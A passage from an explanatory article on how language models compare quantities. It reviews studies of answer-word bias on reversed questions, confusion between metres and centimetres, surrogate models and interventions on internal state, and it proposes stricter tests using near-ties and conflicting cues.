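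phi-4 is cautious. It tends to say that using a tool isn't wise and that using it is a mistake, which is at least a consistent position. Seven of the 16 models kept their caution under all three reversed wordings. Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4-32B, in contrast, mostly say "no" to either wording, as do the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models. The remaining five models gave mixed or unusable results.

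The four models that favour "no" said "yes" to at most 20 percent of the "wise" questions and, with one exception, to at most 26 percent of the reversed ones. Apart from that exception, they must have answered "no" to both versions of at least 54 percent of the questions. A few of these answers may be reasonable, because a choice can be neither wise nor a mistake. But only an eighth of the questions are borderline cases, in which a tool goes slightly too far.

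As a check, Dong and colleagues ran the same calculation on JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of an answer word, so its output can't be biased toward a particular word. Its b was −0.20, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Models answered all the reversed questions immediately, without reasoning in writing first. In a separate comparison using only the "wise" wording, written reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-27B's threshold from 2.67 to 1.57. The model said that a rivet gun was not a wise choice for a very loose joint when it answered immediately, but said that it was when it reasoned first. Because this comparison didn't include the reversed questions, it doesn't show whether reasoning weakened the model's tendency to answer "no" or made it less cautious.

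### Tests of newer models

None of the models in Arcuschin and colleagues' main experiment is current. Tests of models released in 2026 mostly use other kinds of questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from that experiment.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question asked whether an item had a certain label and the other asked whether it did not. The researchers measured the model's answers in two ways, by using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token and by having it state a probability.

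| Model and method | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 47 | 10 |
| JEV | 31 | 1 |

The same model leaned strongly towards "no" with one method and towards "yes" with the other, so answer-word bias isn't a fixed trait of a model. McNemar's test gives z values of about −13.6, 4.9 and 5.3 for the three rows, too far from zero to be luck. JEV's result shows that a model can lean towards accepting statements even when it has no answer word to choose.

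*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers 29 models, mostly open ones but also Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. A typical item states that someone will probably be at a party, then asks either whether it is true or whether it is false that they might be there. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

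They also found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that have the same meaning but are negated differently, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" People often use the second form when they expect agreement, so a "yes" to it is hard to interpret. Anyone writing reversed questions should avoid that form.

GPT-5.4 did much better on the logic problems in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026). It was consistent on 98.6 percent of negation flips without written reasoning and on 92.3 percent with a high level of it. Its accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 98.9 to 92.9 percent, so the drop in consistency doesn't mean reasoning made it worse at negation in particular. GPT-5.4-mini's consistency on negation flips hardly changed, from 94.6 percent without reasoning to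 94.0 percent with it.

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on spatial reasoning. The models were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6 Luna, all with a high level of reasoning. They moved through photographs of real rooms, looking for the objects they needed to answer questions about distance and direction. Some questions were mirrored, so the answer to one determined the answer to the other.

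When these models explored on their own, they contradicted themselves on 10 to 37 percent of mirrored questions about where things lie from an object's point of view. When they were given the views they needed, the best models broke fewer than 2.5 percent of all the logical links between questions. That figure includes other, possibly easier questions, so the improvement on mirrored ones may be smaller. But missing evidence probably explains many of the contradictions, since a model exploring on its own had access to only its starting view and the eight most recent ones.

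## Does answering both wordings correctly show a real comparison?

A model can correctly name the Nile as the longer river and the Danube as the shorter without comparing their lengths. Only the comparing word changed between the two questions, so two correct answers show that this word affected the model's answer, unless the model was lucky. They don't show whether the lengths affected it, because the lengths stayed the same. For example, a signed popularity rule, which picks the better-known river for "longer" and the lesser-known one for "shorter", gets both questions right whenever the better-known river is longer.

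Getting many pairs right is better evidence of a real comparison, because the model's answers must depend on something correlated with length. But if one river in each pair is ten times as long as the other, a very rough guide to length is enough to answer correctly.

### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Such questions have two rough guides to the answer, the number and the unit, which are easy to separate. Here, 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours the first length, but a metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours the second.

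They measured how far apart two quantities are with the *quantity margin*:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the two units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m:

margin ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 + (−2) − 0 = −0.04

The margin is negative, so the second length is larger. It is close to zero because 1.1 metres and 1.2 metres are nearly equal. A margin of 1 or −1 would mean that one length was ten times the other.

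A model could answer both wordings of a length comparison correctly while ignoring the units. Suppose it treats the length with the larger number as the larger length. Given 250 cm and 1.2 m, it correctly answers "250 cm" when asked for the larger and "1.2 m" when asked for the smaller. Given 110 cm and 1.2 m, it gets both questions wrong by following the same rule.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. The models answered immediately, without reasoning in writing. All of them became less accurate as the margin approached zero. One test gave these results:

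| Size of the margin | Larger quantity is how many times the smaller | Accuracy, first larger | Accuracy, second larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| Under 0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |

A model that converted the units exactly should not get 7 or 8 percent of pairs wrong when one quantity is at least three times the other. Position bias isn't the main cause either. When the researchers swapped the order of the two quantities, Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest model, chose the same quantity 93.9 percent of the time.

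Accuracy fell in the same way when the question asked for the smaller quantity, though it tended to be a little lower overall. Sasaki and colleagues don't report how often a model gets both wordings right, but we can work out the limits. If a model is right on 77 percent of near-ties in each wording, it gets both right on between 54 and 77 percent of pairs. If it is always right when one quantity is more than ten times the other, it gets both right on all of those pairs. A flipped-pair test that used only such easy pairs would therefore miss the drop in accuracy on near-ties.

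### What predicts the model's preference?

To find out what the answers depended on, Sasaki and colleagues fitted *surrogate models*, simple formulas that predict a language model's preference from chosen features of the question. They defined the preference as the difference between the two possible answers' average log-probability per token. Each surrogate is a weighted sum of the features. They fitted each one to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others.

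The score, R², is the share of the variation in preferences that the surrogate explains. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where a near-tie is a pair with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2:

| Features in the surrogate | R², all pairs | R², near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
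| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The differences in the third row are the two halves of the margin, log r₁ − log r₂ and log s₁ − log s₂.

The crudest features predicted the model's preferences best, especially for near-ties. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that adding up partial cues explains the model's behaviour better than converting both lengths to a common unit and comparing them.

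Part of the contrast comes from the method, though. In a weighted sum, the predicted preference rises in proportion to the margin, so a surrogate based on the margin predicts a weak preference on every near-tie. It would fit badly even if the language model compared the lengths exactly and was equally confident about every pair. When Sasaki and colleagues used small neural networks, which can fit curves and steps, as surrogates, the score for the true margin on near-ties rose from 0.022 to 0.356.

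But a network that used the number difference and the unit difference scored 0.736. Those two differences add up to the margin, so the extra accuracy must come from how the margin is divided between them. For example, 1.1 m and 1.2 m have the same margin as 110 cm and 1.2 m, but only the second pair requires a unit conversion. If the language model is confident about the first pair and unsure about the second, the margin alone won't be enough to predict its preference.

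This example also suggests a less damning explanation for the near-tie results. The model may compare lengths well when they share a unit and have trouble only with conversion. Repeating the near-tie analysis on pairs with different units would help test this explanation.

The two crude cues also did badly in the setting where pairs mixed metric and imperial lengths. They explained 0.703 of the variation, compared with 0.777 for the true margin, and both surrogates did worse on near-ties than predicting the average. A metre is only slightly longer than a yard, so knowing only which unit is larger may not help much. Cues that included rough sizes scored 0.851 on all pairs and 0.303 on near-ties.

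### Changing the model's internal state

A surrogate can predict a model's preferences without using the same information as the model. Sasaki and colleagues therefore also changed the model's internal state to see whether its answers would change.

The researchers first trained a procedure to find one part of the model's state that corresponded to the number difference and another to the unit difference. Then, while the model processed one question, they replaced the number part with the one from a second question and the unit part with the one from a third. Suppose the second question has a number difference of 3 and the third has a unit difference of −2. The sum is 1, so the model should choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was.

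In Qwen3-4B-Base, 88 to 94 percent of answers matched the prediction, depending on the layer, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Deliberately mixing up the two parts reduced the match to about chance. So the model's state contains information about the two differences, and changing it changes the answer.

The researchers also intervened on the two lengths converted to a common scale. On matched questions, these interventions worked 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the number and unit differences. The lower rate is still far above chance, so the model may also represent the converted lengths to some extent. Sasaki and colleagues say that exact and rough methods could coexist in one model and that their results don't rule out exact computation.

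All the interventions used questions asking for the larger quantity, so they don't show how the model reverses its answer when asked for the smaller one.

### A shortcut or an imperfect comparison?

Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a *heuristic* if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. The number difference and the unit difference both fit this definition, but adding them gives the exact margin. For example, when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, 110 is about 92 times 1.2, but a metre is 100 times a centimetre, so 1.2 m is longer. Someone who reasons this way fully resolves the comparison without converting either length.

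So separate cues can support a real comparison, but using them too crudely is a shortcut. A model that uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger has to treat 110 cm and 1.2 m exactly like 130 cm and 1.2 m, because in both pairs the first number and the second unit are larger. If it favours the larger number, it gets both wordings wrong for the first pair and both right for the second. It never gives the two wordings identical answers, so it doesn't show the usual sign of a failure to compare, even though its answers don't depend on which length is greater.

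There is also a case for calling this an imperfect comparison. The number and the unit together determine a length, whereas a river's fame or its place in the question does not. The mistakes are also concentrated where a small error in judging size would change the answer. People, too, seem to process the number and the unit separately. Huber, Bahnmueller and colleagues (2015), in *Testing a model of componential processing of multi-symbol numbers*, found that people took longer to compare measurements when the number and the unit favoured different answers, but this doesn't mean that they couldn't compare lengths.

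Qwen3-4B-Base probably falls somewhere between matching the phrasing and making a genuine comparison. Its answers depend on the sizes of the numbers and units, so it isn't just matching the phrasing, but it can't reliably say which of two similar lengths is greater. Reporting how small a difference can get before the model stops getting both questions right would be more informative than choosing between the two descriptions.

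Researchers had found something similar in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave it unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that began in 1732 and ended in a year starting with 17. GPT-2 mostly completed the year with two digits above 32. No single neuron they examined could do this, but the combined output of ten came close. When the sentence gave the end year and left the start year blank, GPT-2 used the same mechanism and wrongly predicted a later year. The researchers described its ability as something between memorisation and generalisation.

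Models that write out their reasoning may have less trouble with units. In an example from Sasaki and colleagues, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B correctly converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. They looked at only a few such outputs and didn't measure how often the model converted units correctly.

### Can a model order things without knowing their values?

The three-step account of comparison includes finding two values, but a model may be able to order things without finding their values. Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, using the manifestos of eight political parties in Japan and South Korea. Trained coders had already worked out what percentage of each manifesto was about each policy issue, such as the environment or the military.

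Attia and Chudziak tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without showing them the party manifestos. They asked the models to rate how much a party emphasized an issue on a four-level scale, from "not a stated priority" (under 1 percent of the manifesto) to "core priority" (at least 10 percent). They also asked which of a country's four parties emphasized the issue most and which emphasized it least.

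| Task | Models' accuracy | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give one party's level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the score from giving the same answer every time, such as always naming one party. The models scored much higher than this at ordering parties and lower at placing them on the scale. The models gave a "don't know" answer in 13.8 percent of cases, but this doesn't explain the poor placements, because only about 26 percent of the other answers were correct.

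The levels the models gave were mostly too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2 percent of the time, when the true figure was 33.7 percent. Even so, the levels were often in the right order. Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels each model had given them, and the top-ranked party was correct in 52.8 percent of the 36 cases without a tie for first place. When asked directly, the models were right 60.0 percent of the time on the same cases, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

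This contrasts with the results for rivers and cities, where Lehmann and colleagues found that models' own numbers gave a better order than their direct comparisons. Attia and Chudziak suggest that the results differ because training text gives river lengths as numbers, whereas people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but seldom give percentages. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, placement accuracy rose to 95.6 percent. This shows that the models could use the scale, although they only had to copy the answer.

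These results show that a model can often get the order right without giving accurate values. It may still have a value for each party, but one that is too high. It may also remember reading that a certain party cares most about welfare, and so can name that party without comparing anything.

Singh (2026) removed both possibilities in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*. Singh made up 10 to 20 items with a hidden order but no values, and trained very small networks only on comparisons between neighbours. The networks still learned to compare distant items correctly, although this ability faded if training continued for too long.

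Inside the networks, the items had lined up roughly in order, as if each had a score. Singh shows that, under simplifying assumptions, training that favours small internal values should space these scores evenly:

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

Here i is an item's place in the order, counting from 0, N is the number of items, and γ is the gap between neighbours. The scores of items i and j differ by γ(j − i), so a network that can separate neighbours can separate distant items even more easily. The networks were more confident about items that were further apart, as this predicts.

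A model can answer a comparison question without retrieving two measurements if it can place both things on a common scale. That scale can come entirely from other comparisons. Singh found a similar ordering of digits and size words in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but didn't test whether the model used this ordering to answer questions.

In other cases, models seem to use values. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They found a direction in the model's internal state that tracked birth years, then shifted the model's state for the second person along it. This changed the model's answer more often than a shift in a random direction did. The effect was less clear for latitudes, where the model's answers were close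 to guesses. They counted any changed answer as a success, even if the new answer was wrong for the shifted birth year, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions on numbers and units.

### Stricter tests

Several additions to a flipped pair make it harder for a model to succeed without comparing the two things.

| Addition | Example | What success makes less likely | What it leaves open |
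|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Compare 1.2 m with 110 cm, then with 130 cm | The model uses only crude cues | Whether it compares values it has to recall |
| Conflicting cues | Ask about the Thames and the longer but less famous Vilyuy | The model goes by fame | Whether it uses a cue that nobody varied |
| Unfamiliar comparing words | Ask which river is "less lengthy" | The model has learned to switch answers when it sees certain words | What it knows about the rivers |
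| Invented things with stated values | Give two made-up rivers lengths of 412 km and 398 km, then exchange them | The model relies on reputation or remembered comparisons | Whether it would compare real rivers the same way |
| Changes to the internal state | Alter the part that tracks one river's length | The information is present but unused | Whether the model also uses other information |

Near-ties are useful for testing even stronger models. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 chose the larger of two numbers written in different notations 94 percent of the time, and its mistakes were especially common when the numbers were close. But with real rivers, a model can fail a near-tie because it has one length slightly wrong, and published lengths for the same river can differ by more than the gap between the two rivers. Stating the lengths in the prompt avoids this problem, but the question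 then no longer tests recall.

The additions work best together. If the more famous river is the longer one in every near-tie, a model can still answer correctly by treating fame as a sign of length. If the less famous river is longer only in pairs with a large difference in length, a rough idea of each length is enough. A stronger test would use pairs that are close in length, with the less famous river longer in half of them, and ask each question in both wordings and both orders.
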